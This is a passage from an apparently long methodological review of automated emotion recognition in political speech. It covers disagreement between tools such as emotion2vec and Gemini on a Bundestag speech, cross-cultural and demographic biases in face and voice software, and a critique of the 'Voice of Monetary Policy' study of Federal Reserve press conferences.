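Some researchers deal with disagreement by merging the scores. In the fourth master's thesis, Lynch (2021), *Exploration of a Multimodal Emotion Recognition System*, used 50 videos of Irish politicians and combined a face score and a voice score as 0.8 × face + 0.2 × voice, with weights from earlier research. Joy counted as dominant if the sum exceeded 0.5, and a further step brought in positive words from the transcript. With these weights, a face score above 0.625 is enough even if the voice score is 0, but a voice score of 1 is not enough if the face score is 0, so the result follows the face when the two conflict.

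### A speech to the Bundestag

The Dublin tools are several years old. Dietrich compared two newer ones, emotion2vec and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a speech about energy policy that Felix Banaszak gave to the German parliament on 5 March 2026. The speech lasts about four minutes and has 51 segments. The two tools' scores correlated at 0.239 for arousal (p = 0.091) and 0.200 for valence (p = 0.159), neither statistically significant. With so few segments, the 95% intervals are wide, about −0.04 to 0.48 for arousal and −0.08 to 0.45 for valence, so the true agreement could be anywhere from nil to moderate.

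Gemini gave the speech a mean valence of −0.56, which is strongly negative, while emotion2vec gave it 0.04, which is neutral. A newspaper would report the speech as bitter or even-tempered depending on which tool it used.

emotion2vec scored the sound of each segment separately, while Gemini had the whole recording and the transcript. This difference affected how they scored Banaszak's remark "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"). emotion2vec classed it as happy, with a valence of +0.74, while Gemini gave it −0.90, which fits the negative wording. When Dietrich converts class probabilities to valence, "happy" has a weight of 0.90 and the next highest weight is 0.20, for "surprised". The probability of "happy" must therefore have been at least 0.77, so emotion2vec strongly favoured that label. Dietrich attributes the error to the energy in Banaszak's voice. Jiang's results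 for Chinese speeches are consistent with this, since joy and anger scores for the voice both rose with pitch (correlations of 0.62 and 0.55).

### Sarcasm and irony

A tool that has the words can easily interpret the remark about embarrassment, because Banaszak said what he meant. Sarcasm is harder. If a member calls a failed policy "a brilliant plan, minister", the words are positive but the intention is hostile. The voice may sound flat or amused, and a listener also needs to know that the plan failed. A text score will probably be wrong about such a remark, and a voice score can be right only if the speaker's tone reveals the sarcasm.

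Gemini labelled 14 of the 51 segments as sarcastic. Dietrich lists scores for 11 of these. Gemini's valence was negative for all 11, averaging −0.53, while emotion2vec's was positive for five, negative for five and zero for one, averaging near zero. One of the 11 begins "Die drei von der Tankstelle" ("The three from the filling station"), the title of a 1930 German film comedy. Gemini gave it −0.20 and emotion2vec gave it +0.33.

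Emotion2vec may not have been wrong there. Someone joking at an opponent's expense may well sound cheerful, in which case a score of vocal delivery should be positive, even though a score of the speaker's attitude to the opponent should be negative. No human listener rated these segments, so nobody knows whether all 14 were sarcastic, or how many sarcastic remarks Gemini missed. A proper test would take remarks that several German speakers agree are sarcastic, including some with positive wording, and count how many each tool scores as negative.

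### Confident and wrong

Many tools give a confidence score with each label, and researchers often use it to discard doubtful cases. To test Gemini's confidence scores, Dietrich gave it the 535 clips of EMO-DB one at a time and asked it to name the emotion in its own words. He then mapped its answers to the database's labels, counting "Verärgerung" (annoyance) as anger, for example. The answers agreed with the labels for 30.1% of the clips, with an average confidence of 0.82.

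| Emotion acted | Average confidence | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.86 | 37 of 127 (29%) |
| Neutral | 0.83 | 52 of 79 (66%) |
| Happiness | 0.83 | 21 of 71 (30%) |
| Boredom | 0.81 | 10 of 81 (12%) |
| Disgust | 0.81 | 0 of 46 (0%) |
| Sadness | 0.80 | 22 of 62 (35%) |
| Fear | 0.77 | 19 of 69 (28%) |

The match rate ranged from 0% to 66%, while confidence stayed between 0.77 and 0.86. Confidence was highest for anger, where most answers didn't match. Discarding clips with confidence below 0.8 would probably have left most of the mismatches.

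The 30% understates how well Gemini did, because free answers are hard to mark. It called many of the disgust clips annoyance, contempt or resignation, and a human listener might accept "contempt" for some of them. Gemini failed more clearly on boredom, which it usually labelled as neutral or factual speech, although Dietrich found it easy to recognise when he listened to the clips himself. The ten sentences in EMO-DB are emotionally neutral, so a model that relies on the words would tend to make this mistake. Relying on words would hurt Gemini on actors but help it with Banaszak, whose words carried much of the emotion.

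A classifier's probabilities can mislead in the same way. openVokaturi scored one two-second piece as 99.99% angry, while openSMILE gave it a probability of anger of at most 2.6%, so at least one was wrong. In the test of eight commercial classifiers, human observers' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than any program's confidence was to its own, so the problem is not confined to language models.

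### Language models as judge and contestant

Dietrich concludes that Gemini captures political emotion substantially better than an acoustic model alone. Gemini's valence scores had a correlation of 0.664 with scores from TRUST, a system that rates political statements for pathos, or emotional appeal. The correlation for the acoustic model, emotion2vec, was 0.097.

TRUST is itself a panel of language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each statement in the role of a critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a balanced judge and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a benevolent one. A further model then takes the median. Gemini's performance is therefore judged partly by its own scores, which can decide the result. If the other two models give −1 and 0, Gemini's score determines which is the median.

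Gemini's valence and the panel's scores agree more closely than the paper reports. Dietrich lists both for the 41 segments that the panel scored. All 17 segments with a Gemini valence of −0.7 or lower received a negative panel score, and all 21 with −0.5 or higher received 0 or +1. The three segments at −0.6 were mixed. The rank correlation for these 41 segments is about 0.88. The published 0.664 covers all 51 segments, and the published averages can be reproduced only if the ten segments the panel skipped were entered as 0. "Das ist wirklich peinlich" is not among the 41, so the panel score of 0 that Dietrich interprets for it may be one of these filled-in zeros.

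Such close agreement could mean that both are right, or that similar models make similar judgments about the same words. The other two judges don't rule out the second possibility, since large language models agree with one another about emotion in written posts more than people do. Dietrich names a different limitation, that Gemini produced both the emotion scores and the labels for rhetorical devices.

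The panel rates how far language divides or unifies society, not emotion, on a scale from −2 (actively divides) to +2 (unifies). An angry speech against a foreign invader could score as unifying. The near-zero correlation between emotion2vec and this scale is therefore weak evidence of how well emotion2vec detects anger in a voice, and Dietrich acknowledges that the model and the panel measure different things.

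Gemini may well be better at valence. Licht's Canadian test is stronger evidence for this than the Bundestag study, because Gemini's sentiment scores for transcripts closely followed human readers' ratings there, although its arousal scores matched viewers' ratings much less well. The Bundestag study has one speaker and no human ratings, so it can't show which of its tools is closer to what an audience perceives. A few German speakers could rate its 51 segments in under an hour.

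### What disagreement and agreement prove

Two tools that disagree may both be noisy, or one may be good and the other poor. They may also measure different things, as a voice program and a program with a transcript often do. If they are meant to measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated, a simple formula applies:

correlation between the tools = tool A's correlation with the truth × tool B's correlation with the truth

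AFFDEX and Facet had a correlation of 0.12 for joy among Chinese politicians. If their errors are independent, this is the product of each tool's correlation with the truth. Two equally good tools would then each correlate with the truth at √0.12, or about 0.34, but if one reached 0.8, the other would reach only 0.15. For politicians from other countries, the correlation between the tools was 0.35, so equally good tools would each reach about 0.59. The correlation between the tools doesn't show which is better, so when it is as low as 0.12, relying on either one is risky.

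High agreement between tools is weaker evidence, because they often share errors. Two programs that both treat a high-pitched voice as joyful would agree about an angry speaker with a high voice, and both would be wrong. Programs trained on the same data can also share errors, which is one reason to give less weight to the voice programs' agreement on EMO-DB.

The highest correlation Jiang found between two programs was 0.80, for AFFDEX's and Facet's anger scores on actors in RAVDESS, where the right answers are known. Of the 96 angry clips, Facet labelled 29 as angry. AFFDEX labelled 53 clips as angry, but only three of them were, fewer than the seven that random guessing would find. The two programs ranked the clips similarly for anger, but in most of the angry clips another emotion scored higher than anger. A researcher who took the 0.80 as proof that the tools worked would have trusted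 AFFDEX anger labels that were wrong 94% of the time.

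## Tests across cultures, languages and demographic groups

Jiang's programs agreed least about the Chinese politicians, and the data could not show whether the software or the speeches caused this. Any comparison of speakers from different countries has the same problem. It helps to look first at how people judge emotion across cultures, because a program trained on Dutch viewers' labels will repeat those viewers' mistakes about Chinese faces.

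### How well people read other cultures

People usually read the emotions of people from their own culture more accurately than those of people from another, a gap psychologists call the in-group advantage. The most often quoted estimate, 9 percentage points, comes from *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), in which Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled the results of earlier studies. They also found that people recognised emotions in every culture at better than chance. The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by shared nationality, physical distance and telephone traffic. Members of a majority were worse at reading a minority than the minority was at reading them.

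In *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, Laukka and Elfenbein combined 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. They again found that listeners recognized emotions at rates above chance and did better with speakers from their own cultural group.

The leading explanation for the in-group advantage in recognizing emotions is that cultures have emotional dialects, small differences in how people express the same feeling. Dialects cannot be the whole cause, because according to *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* (2025), the advantage also appears among people who share a language and culture when an experiment merely sorts them into groups. Race seems to matter less than culture. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, 234 African American, European American, African and European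 students judged African American and European American faces and voices, and the advantage appeared "sometimes by culture, less often by race".

### A balanced test with Dutch and Chinese faces

Many older experiments had a flaw that the psychologist David Matsumoto pointed out in 2002. If only Chinese viewers take part and they do better on Chinese faces than on others, the Chinese faces may simply be easier to read. A sound test needs viewers from each culture in the study to judge faces from all of them.

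In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) showed silent clips of Dutch and Chinese people to 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese viewers. For each clip, viewers picked one of eight emotions, four positive and four negative. The people in the clips had posed each emotion and had also recounted a real event in which they felt it, then chosen the few seconds that best showed the feeling.

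| Clips | Dutch viewers' lead on Dutch faces | Dutch viewers' lead on Chinese faces |
|---|---|---|
| Posed | 5.3 points | 2 points |
| Spontaneous | 2 points | 1 point (not significant) |

Dutch viewers were better overall, and Chinese viewers did not outperform them even on Chinese faces. Both groups found the posed Chinese faces easier than the posed Dutch ones. Cong and colleagues therefore reject a mutual in-group advantage. Own-culture pairings still averaged about 1.7 points higher than cross-culture pairings for posed clips and 0.5 points higher for spontaneous ones, but both differences are far below 9.

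The team dropped every clip that viewers from the same culture could not recognise above chance. This filter should favour own-culture viewers, which makes the lack of an own-culture advantage more convincing. It may also explain why the Chinese faces were easier to read. The filter removed more of the Chinese clips, leaving 147 spontaneous ones against 207 Dutch ones, so those that remained should be easier to recognise.

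Earlier experiments with spontaneous expressions gave conflicting results, which Cong and colleagues attribute partly to the test materials. One experiment used photographs selected to show identical muscle movements in both cultures, which excludes any cultural dialect. Another, with Canadian and Chinese viewers, found an in-group advantage for both posed and spontaneous clips, but covered only anger and disgust.

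### What the answer format does to the result

All these viewers chose their answers from a list. Someone who could tell only pleasant from unpleasant would score 25% on Cong and colleagues' task, twice the chance level of 12.5%, without recognising any specific emotion. Choosing from a list may also lower the scores of people who see several emotions in one face, as East Asian viewers more often do, which is one proposed reason the Dutch viewers scored higher.

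The dispute is sharpest over small-scale societies, where people have had little chance to learn Western expressions from films. In 2010 Disa Sauter, Frank Eisner and colleagues told a short emotional story to listeners from the Himba, a herding people in north-western Namibia, and asked which of two vocal sounds fitted it. The listeners did better than chance for the basic emotions. In 2014 Maria Gendron, Debi Roberson and colleagues asked Himba listeners to describe such sounds in their own words, and the listeners rarely used the expected emotion terms. When offered a choice instead, they succeeded only if the wrong option differed from the right one in valence.

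Listeners judged arousal better across cultures. According to a Penn State textbook, Himba listeners and a comparison group in Boston could both judge how aroused most of the sounds were. The Boston group did better, largely because the Himba often mislabelled low-arousal emotions such as sadness.

Free description understates recognition. A listener who says that someone has died has plainly heard grief, but a coder looking for the word "sad" might mark the answer wrong. Choosing from a list overstates recognition, so the true rate probably lies between the two. Scores also differ by country, even with a matching task. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces results for short wordless sounds from Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues, who tested people in ten industrialised countries and a remote village in Bhutan. The 52 Americans averaged 83.4%, and South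 Koreans scored significantly lower than Americans, Germans, New Zealanders, Poles and Pakistanis.

### Shared structure in very large samples

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks instead of rating tasks of this sort. They analyzed 6 million videos from 144 countries and recorded which expressions occurred in which settings, such as weddings or sports. About 70% of that pattern was common to 12 world regions. In *Deep learning reveals what vocal bursts express in different cultures* (2023), Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues had people in five countries imitate and judge sighs, laughs and shrieks, and found that the meanings were 79% shared.

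These results are the strongest quantitative evidence for universality, but their weak point is the labels. In the video study, English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions the network learned from, so it applied one group's reading of faces to all 144 countries. Cowen also founded Hume AI, which sells emotion recognition.

van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, complain that another of Cowen's cross-cultural studies relied on one co-author to translate the emotion terms. Their own analysis of speech gives a much smaller shared part. They gathered 3,252 minutes of recordings by 432 people whose intended emotion was known, and reduced each recording to seven acoustic measures, such as loudness and pitch variation. They then built a model in layers. The bottom layer links sound to emotion in the same way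 for everyone, and further layers adjust that link for culture, sex and the individual speaker.

| Layers in the model | Average recall (chance 14.3%) |
|---|---|
| Same link for everyone | 40.8% |
| Plus culture | 48.6% |
| Plus culture, sex and speaker | 69.8% |

Only 20% to 25% of the full model's prediction came from the layer that everyone shares. The individual speaker contributed most for every emotion except surprise. The percentages in the table are for the recordings used to fit the model. When van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri tested a model of this type on speakers who were not in its training data, recall was 22.7%.

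The 70% and the 20% to 25% are compatible because they measure different things. Averaging over millions of videos removes individual habits and leaves what people in a region have in common, but those habits still affect a prediction about one recording. An emotion score for a president is a prediction about one person, so the 20% to 25% is more relevant. However, it is based on only seven acoustic measures, and current speech encoders extract far more.

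### Speech software in a new language

The effect of language is hard to isolate because corpora usually differ in other ways too. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, come closer than most by using MSP-Podcast and its Taiwanese Mandarin counterpart, BIIC-Podcast, which has similar recordings and the same labelling protocol. They trained the speech encoder WavLM on 104 hours of English and tested it on Mandarin.

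On the development data, the English-trained model's correlations with Taiwanese listeners' ratings were only about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than those of a model trained on 102 hours of Mandarin. The researchers then trained the English model further on a few hours of Mandarin. The table shows correlations on the final test for the versions that did best on the development data.

| Scale | Trained on 102 hours of Mandarin | Trained on English, then adapted | Mandarin used to adapt |
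|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.606 | 0.624 | 10 hours |
| Valence | 0.365 | 0.362 | 20 hours |
| Dominance | 0.130 | 0.183 | 10 hours |

When corpora are matched, a change of language reduces performance surprisingly little, and ten or twenty hours of labelled local speech make up the loss. Moving between dissimilar English corpora reduced it far more. Performance differs more between emotion scales than between languages. Even the model trained on Mandarin explained only about 13% of the variation in valence (0.365 squared). Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that WavLM's mostly English pre-training is the cause, but say this is hard to verify.

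Mandarin is a hard case because it uses pitch to distinguish words, which gives speakers less freedom to express emotion through pitch. The syllable "ma", for example, can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold depending on its tone. Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured pitch in acted emotional speech in Chinese, German and English. Average pitch was highest for happiness in Chinese, but for anger in German and English. It was lowest for neutral speech in Chinese and for sadness in the other two. A program that had learned to associate the highest pitch with anger in English or German could therefore mistake happiness for anger in Chinese.

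Pitch is a poor guide to valence even within one language. Across the three languages, angry speech was 4.8 semitones higher than neutral speech (about 32% higher in frequency) and happy speech was 4.6 semitones higher, so pitch barely separates the two. Emotion explained only 8% of the variation in average pitch, and most of the rest was between men and women. The German recordings all come from one male actor, so some apparent features of German may be particular to him.

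Geng and colleagues also tested six Chinese listeners who had never learned German and six Germans who had never learned Chinese. The listeners generally did better than the software in a language foreign to both. After further training on the target language, the software came close to native listeners. The panel was small, but the result agrees with Halmai and Gosztolya's finding that local data matters more than a model's starting point.

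Neighbouring research suggests that tone languages also cause trouble for other uses of prosody:

- In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026), models that detect which word a speaker stresses did worst on Chinese. Models carried over well from one Romance language to another, but accuracy fell substantially between Chinese and the Romance or Germanic languages. Training on all the languages together removed much of the problem. Human annotators also agreed less about Chinese, so tone may not be the only cause.
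- *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar boundary for software that looks for depression in the voice. Models transferred among European languages such as German, Hungarian and Italian, and failed between tonal and non-tonal ones.

Emphasis and depression are not emotions, and the good transfer of arousal to Mandarin suggests that its prediction there relies heavily on loudness, which is less tied to the words. In *Speaker Style-Aware Phoneme Anchoring for Improved Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Upadhyay, Busso and Lee (2025) identify differences in speech sounds between languages and in style between speakers as obstacles to transfer. They improved results on the English and Taiwanese podcasts by matching speech sounds and grouping speakers with similar styles. Their focus on speakers fits van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's finding that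 individuals differ more than cultures.

### Faces by age

Software that reads facial expressions has been trained mostly on images of people in their twenties, while many heads of government are over 60. In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) examined the datasets used to train software to detect action units. The datasets contain 526 people and more than a million frames, 71% of which show someone aged 20 to 30. Four coders estimated most of the ages from appearance. One of the programs they audited, NISL2020, was trained to detect action units on 67 people, two of whom were over 55.

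They tested NISL2020 and OpenFace, a popular free toolkit, on people who were not in the programs' training data. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The test sets and some of the action units differed between the two programs, so only the trend down each column is meaningful.

| Age | NISL2020: people | NISL2020: F1 | OpenFace: people | OpenFace: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 13 | 0.723 | 18 | 0.392 |
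| 15–24 | 166 | 0.617 | 96 | 0.371 |
| 25–34 | 219 | 0.600 | 34 | 0.376 |
| 35–44 | 23 | 0.572 | 4 | 0.309 |
| 45–54 | 9 | 0.296 | 2 | 0.300 |
| 55–64 | 9 | 0.224 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 65–74 | 5 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.059 |
| 75–84 | 1 | 0.218 | none | none |

Pahl and colleagues say the strongest bias they found was by age. NISL2020's F1 score for detecting a lowered brow, the movement most associated with anger, was 0.404 for people aged 15 to 24 and 0.027 for those aged 55 to 64.

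The fall is steep, but age probably doesn't explain all of it. The NISL2020 test included only 24 people over 45, and the OpenFace test only four. Most of these older people came from a single collection of low-quality videos of patients with shoulder pain, on which NISL2020 scored just 0.271 overall. The children, who had the best results, came mainly from the collection with the best picture quality, so the effects of age and picture quality are hard to separate in these data.

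*Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, a smaller audit by Kim, Bryant and colleagues, removes this doubt by using standardised photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. It tested four commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound). All four were least accurate on people aged 69 to 80 and most accurate on those aged 19 to 31. None exceeded 68% on the older group, although human judges had identified the emotions in the final set with at least 95% accuracy. Differences between men and women did not explain the gap. Age therefore affects accuracy even with good pictures, at least for posed photographs and the systems of 2019 and 2020.

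Folds and drooping eyelids are a likely reason for these errors. A program trained mostly on smooth faces may mistake a permanent crease between the brows for a muscle contraction. Subtracting a speaker's own average, as Ng did for the Federal Reserve chairs, would remove this error when it is constant, but would not recover missed expressions.

Multimodal models have this problem too. All five that Licht examined exaggerated the effect of age on arousal, and nobody has identified the cause.

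### Faces by skin colour, and glasses

A program has to find a face before it can score the expression. NISL2020 uses the MTCNN detector, which found the face in only 49% of frames of African Americans in the audit, compared with 95% of frames of other people. Most of the failures came from one collection with a dark blue background and soft lighting, where MTCNN found 20% of the faces of African American women, 7% of those of African American men and more than 98% of everyone else's. The gap was smaller on a brighter collection, where it found 86% of the faces of African Americans and 94% of those of European Americans.

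On frames where MTCNN detected a face, NISL2020 performed almost equally well across groups, with F1 scores from 0.54 for African Americans to 0.64 for Asians. If frames where MTCNN missed the face count as errors, these scores fall to 0.18 and 0.62, so an audit of only the scored frames would miss most of the gap.

Other programs make more errors on different groups. OpenFace did best on African Americans (0.448) and worse on European Americans (0.374) and Asians (0.301), though its test included only seven Asians. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, found that a standard detector from the Dlib library failed on dark-skinned people in their videos, so they replaced it with MTCNN. Because bias varies between programs, researchers have to check the tool they are using on their own footage. Major and Tomašević also used MTCNN, on leaders from countries including India, Brazil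 and South Africa, and preferred well-lit videos, which should have helped detection.

Glasses also affect accuracy, and many speakers put them on to read. NISL2020's F1 score for detecting the lowered brow was 0.309 without glasses and 0.091 with them. A speaker who wears glasses to read the prepared text and takes them off for questions could appear to change mood.

### When leaders of two countries get different scores

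Major and Tomašević's study of leaders from 15 countries shows how hard national differences are to interpret. The video with the highest neutral score in their sample shows Yukio Edano, then leader of Japan's Constitutional Democratic Party, but Major and Tomašević warn against concluding that Japanese politicians are impassive. Shinzo Abe's videos averaged 0.58 for negative emotion, slightly above the sample average of 0.563, while those of Natsuo Yamaguchi, who led another Japanese party, averaged 0.30. The difference between the two men is more than twice the gap between populists and pluralists (0.116).

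Chance in who was sampled is often enough to explain a difference between countries. Most countries in the study have three leaders with five videos each, and the standard deviation across all videos is 0.185. The standard error of a country's average is 0.185 / √15 = 0.05 if a leader's videos score no more alike than those of different leaders, and 0.185 / √3 = 0.11 if all of a leader's videos score the same. The standard error of the difference between two countries is therefore between 0.07 and 0.15, so a gap smaller than about 0.14 could easily be noise. Major and Tomašević say that their sample is not representative of any of the 15 countries.

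If a larger sample confirmed that Japanese leaders score as more neutral than American ones, at least five explanations would remain, each needing a different study to test it.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The leaders feel different things | Speakers' own reports, made straight after speaking |
| Norms of public display differ | Leaders in public against the same leaders in private, judged by viewers from both countries |
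| The languages sound or look different | Bilingual speakers giving the same message in each language |
| The filming differs | Leaders from both countries at the same podium, under the same cameras |
| The software makes different errors | Frames from each country that people have labelled by hand |

Display norms, the unwritten rules about which emotions to show and how strongly, are the explanation with the best direct evidence. A team led by the Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai compared leaders' official photographs and found wide smiles in the United States and much more modest ones in China and Taiwan (Stanford News, 2016). The team coded the smiles with the Facial Action Coding System and separated calm smiles from excited ones (Fradera, 2016). Tsai attributes the difference to the emotional states that each culture values. Official photographs are good evidence of display norms because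 a leader's staff choose them to show what the office wants to project, but for the same reason they reveal little about how often the leader is happy.

People may allow for cultural norms about expressing emotion when they judge what a speaker feels. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, therefore asked Canadian and Chinese listeners about the speaker's feelings as well as the emotion in the voice. Face and voice software does not allow for these norms unless its developers build that in.

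Software errors can also turn a difference in norms about how broadly to smile into an apparent difference in how often people smile. Suppose leaders in two countries smile in 30% of frames, broadly in one country and faintly in the other. The forerunner of Facet that Yitzhak and colleagues tested missed most of the subtle expressions. At its recognition rates, it would report smiles in 27% of frames in the first country and 6% in the second. Human viewers, at their own recognition rates, would report 26% and 24%.

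Some existing footage can separate the other explanations. Members of Canada's House of Commons speak English and French in the same chamber, so comparing bilingual members' scores in each language would isolate the effect of language fairly well, although members may also change their manner when they switch. The annual debate of the United Nations General Assembly puts leaders from nearly every country at one podium, which removes most differences in filming, but leaders addressing the world may adopt international norms instead of their own.

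### How unequal errors create a national difference

The software's errors need the closest attention because they can produce a difference between countries even when none of the other explanations applies. In two hypothetical countries, leaders look angry to viewers in exactly 20% of frames. A program catches 60% of those frames in both countries, but it wrongly flags as angry 10% of the remaining frames in country A and 25% in country B, where the leaders are older and the halls are darker.

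| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that look angry to viewers | 20% | 20% |
| Correctly flagged | 60% of 20% = 12% | 60% of 20% = 12% |
| Wrongly flagged | 10% of 80% = 8% | 25% of 80% = 20% |
| Share reported as angry | 20% | 32% |

Country B's leaders appear 60% angrier than country A's. Even if they never looked angry, the program would flag 25% of their frames, which is more than it flags for country A's leaders. Country A's figure is correct only because the program happens to miss as many angry frames as it wrongly flags, 8% of the total in each case. More footage would not help, because the errors are consistent.

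A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the damage:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

For country B this gives (0.32 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.20. The rates are hard to measure precisely. If people label 100 frames from country B that do not look angry, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which becomes about 10 points in the corrected share. Reducing the error in the corrected share to 3 points takes about 1,000 such frames, drawn from many speeches so that the same mistake is not repeated in all of them.

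The hand-labelled frames from the 15-country study fall well short of this. The 356 usable frames average about 24 per country, and roughly nine of those would not look negative. A false-positive rate of 26% estimated from nine frames has a standard error of about 15 points, as large as the difference between countries A and B. Major and Tomašević collected the labels to check the classifier overall, and the sample is adequate for that purpose.

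The labels should come from viewers in both countries. Cong and colleagues' results suggest that viewers from one country would not make large errors in judging the other's leaders, but even a difference of a few points between panels would carry over into the correction. If both panels agree that B's leaders look angrier, the difference is in the displays and not in the software, and the remaining explanations are feelings, norms, language and filming.

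## Studies that predict votes and market prices from scores

The evidence so far comes from comparing scores with human ratings, actors' instructions or the output of other software. Some researchers instead defend scores by pointing to what they predict. If a score from a central banker's voice predicts share prices, or one from a judge's voice predicts the judge's vote, the score must carry some information, even if listeners can't agree on how to label the voice.

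*The Voice of Monetary Policy* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2023), published in the *American Economic Review*, is the most prominent study of this kind. It scored all 36 press conferences held between April 2011 and June 2019 after meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell chaired the Federal Reserve during this period.

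### From 692 answers to a share price

The opening remarks at these conferences are scripted, so Gorodnichenko and colleagues used only the chairs' answers to journalists. They extracted 692 answers, most of them one to three minutes long. They represented each one by 180 averages, taken over the whole answer, of its loudness at different frequencies, the shape of its spectrum and the energy at each of the 12 notes of the musical scale.

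They trained a neural network on two acted corpora, RAVDESS and the Toronto set (TESS), using clips of five emotions: happy, pleasantly surprised, neutral, sad and angry. They left out fear and disgust as unlikely at a press conference. The network labelled 84% of the held-back clips correctly. It then gave each of the chairs' answers one of the five labels. Happy and pleasantly surprised counted as positive, and sad and angry as negative. The tone of a press conference is

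tone = (positive answers − negative answers) / (positive answers + negative answers)

which runs from −1 to +1. In March 2019 Powell had 25 positive answers and one negative, so the tone was 24/26 = 0.92. Neutral answers drop out of the formula. Yellen's session of December 2014 had one positive answer, four neutral and ten negative, which gives −9/11 = −0.82. With the neutral answers in the denominator it would be −0.60.

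The last step relates tone to prices. For each horizon from 0 to 15 days, Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimated

change in share prices = b₀ + b₁ × tone + b₂ × text sentiment + controls

The change runs from the market's opening on the day of the meeting to its close on the later day. To measure text sentiment, a language model sorted the committee's statement, the chair's remarks and the answers into dovish (favouring low interest rates) and hawkish (favouring high ones). The controls are three measures of how far the Fed's decisions surprised investors and one of how loose its policy already was. The sample also includes 32 meetings without a press conference, with tone set to zero.

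On the day itself, the estimate of b₁ for the S&P 500 index was small and not statistically significant. It grew to about 100 basis points, or 1%, after five days and then levelled off. One unit of tone is the step from an even mix of answers to an entirely positive set. The standard deviation of tone was 0.75, so a one-standard-deviation difference between sessions went with a difference of about 75 basis points in the index's response. Gorodnichenko and colleagues note that this is as large as the response to a typical surprise in the Fed's hints about future interest rates. A positive tone also went with lower expected volatility and lower expected inflation, while government bonds did not respond significantly. The share price result held up in many checks, including a separate average for each chair and text scores given by human readers.

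### The table of answers

The *Online Appendix for "The Voice of Monetary Policy"* lists the label counts for every session. The network labelled only 30 of the 692 answers neutral, which is surprisingly few for a central bank. Of these, 28 were Yellen's, two were Powell's, and none were among Bernanke's 243 answers. In the Spanish television debates described earlier, human listeners rated three quarters of the clips they agreed on as calm.

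The labels vary widely across Powell's eight sessions. The last column gives the text sentiment of the same meetings, taken from another table in the appendix. Positive values are dovish.

| Powell's press conference | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Tone | Text sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2018 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| 13 June 2018 | 0 | 0 | 22 | −1.00 | −0.03 |
| 26 September 2018 | 9 | 0 | 15 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
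| 19 December 2018 | 0 | 0 | 21 | −1.00 | 0.17 |
| 30 January 2019 | 16 | 2 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 20 March 2019 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 1 May 2019 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 19 June 2019 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −1.00 | −0.15 |

Within three months, Powell went from 25 positive answers out of 26 to 20 negative answers out of 20. The table has four sessions in which all of his answers were negative, although the article lists five. Bernanke had five sessions in which every answer was positive, so all the answers had the same sign in nine of the 36 sessions.

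Excluding neutral answers, the press conference an answer comes from accounts for about 56% of the variation between positive and negative labels. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Labels within a press conference ought to vary more than this, because the answers respond to different questions from different journalists. Something that lasts for the whole press conference is therefore affecting the labels. It could be the chair's mood, the policy message of the day, or the way the sound was recorded.

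### Mood or microphone

The following points about recordings are inferences, because nobody has published a test of them. The network learned from acted corpora, which have the weaknesses described under the benchmark tests, and the mix of voices adds to the problem. Based on the published sizes of TESS and RAVDESS, about 70% of the clips for the five emotions come from the two actresses in TESS. Men supply about 15% of the clips, but two of the three chairs are men. The 84% accuracy also includes results on voices that were in the training data. If the network did as well on TESS as the best encoder in Ma and colleagues' tests, it was right on only about 47% of the RAVDESS clips.

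The training clips are also single sentences, while a chair's answer lasts minutes. Averaging over minutes smooths out the rises and falls of the voice but keeps whatever is constant, such as the speaker's vocal quality, the microphone and the echo of the room. Loudness is a particular worry because the usual form of the loudness features quadruples when the recording is six decibels louder, and the appendix mentions converting all files to one sampling rate but no step that evens out their volume.

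The network's design would pass such differences straight on to the labels. Gorodnichenko and colleagues describe its inner layers as linear, meaning that each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers before it. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so apart from a random element in training, the whole network amounts to one set of 180 weights per emotion. Suppose the microphone setting on a given day adds a fixed amount to the features. The raw values for "happy" and "angry" then each shift by a constant amount across all answers in the session. If the gap between the two changes enough, every answer switches sign, which is the pattern in the table.

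A lasting mood would produce the same pattern, but the correlation between Powell's tone and text sentiment favours a real signal. It is 0.86 across his eight sessions, calculated from the table above, although the network was not given the words. His voice scored as positive in exactly the three sessions with the most dovish texts. Those sessions were consecutive, however, so a change in recording between January and May 2019 would explain the scores equally well. The correlation is 0.07 for Yellen and −0.24 for Bernanke, so if the voice score reflects the message, it seems to do so only for Powell.

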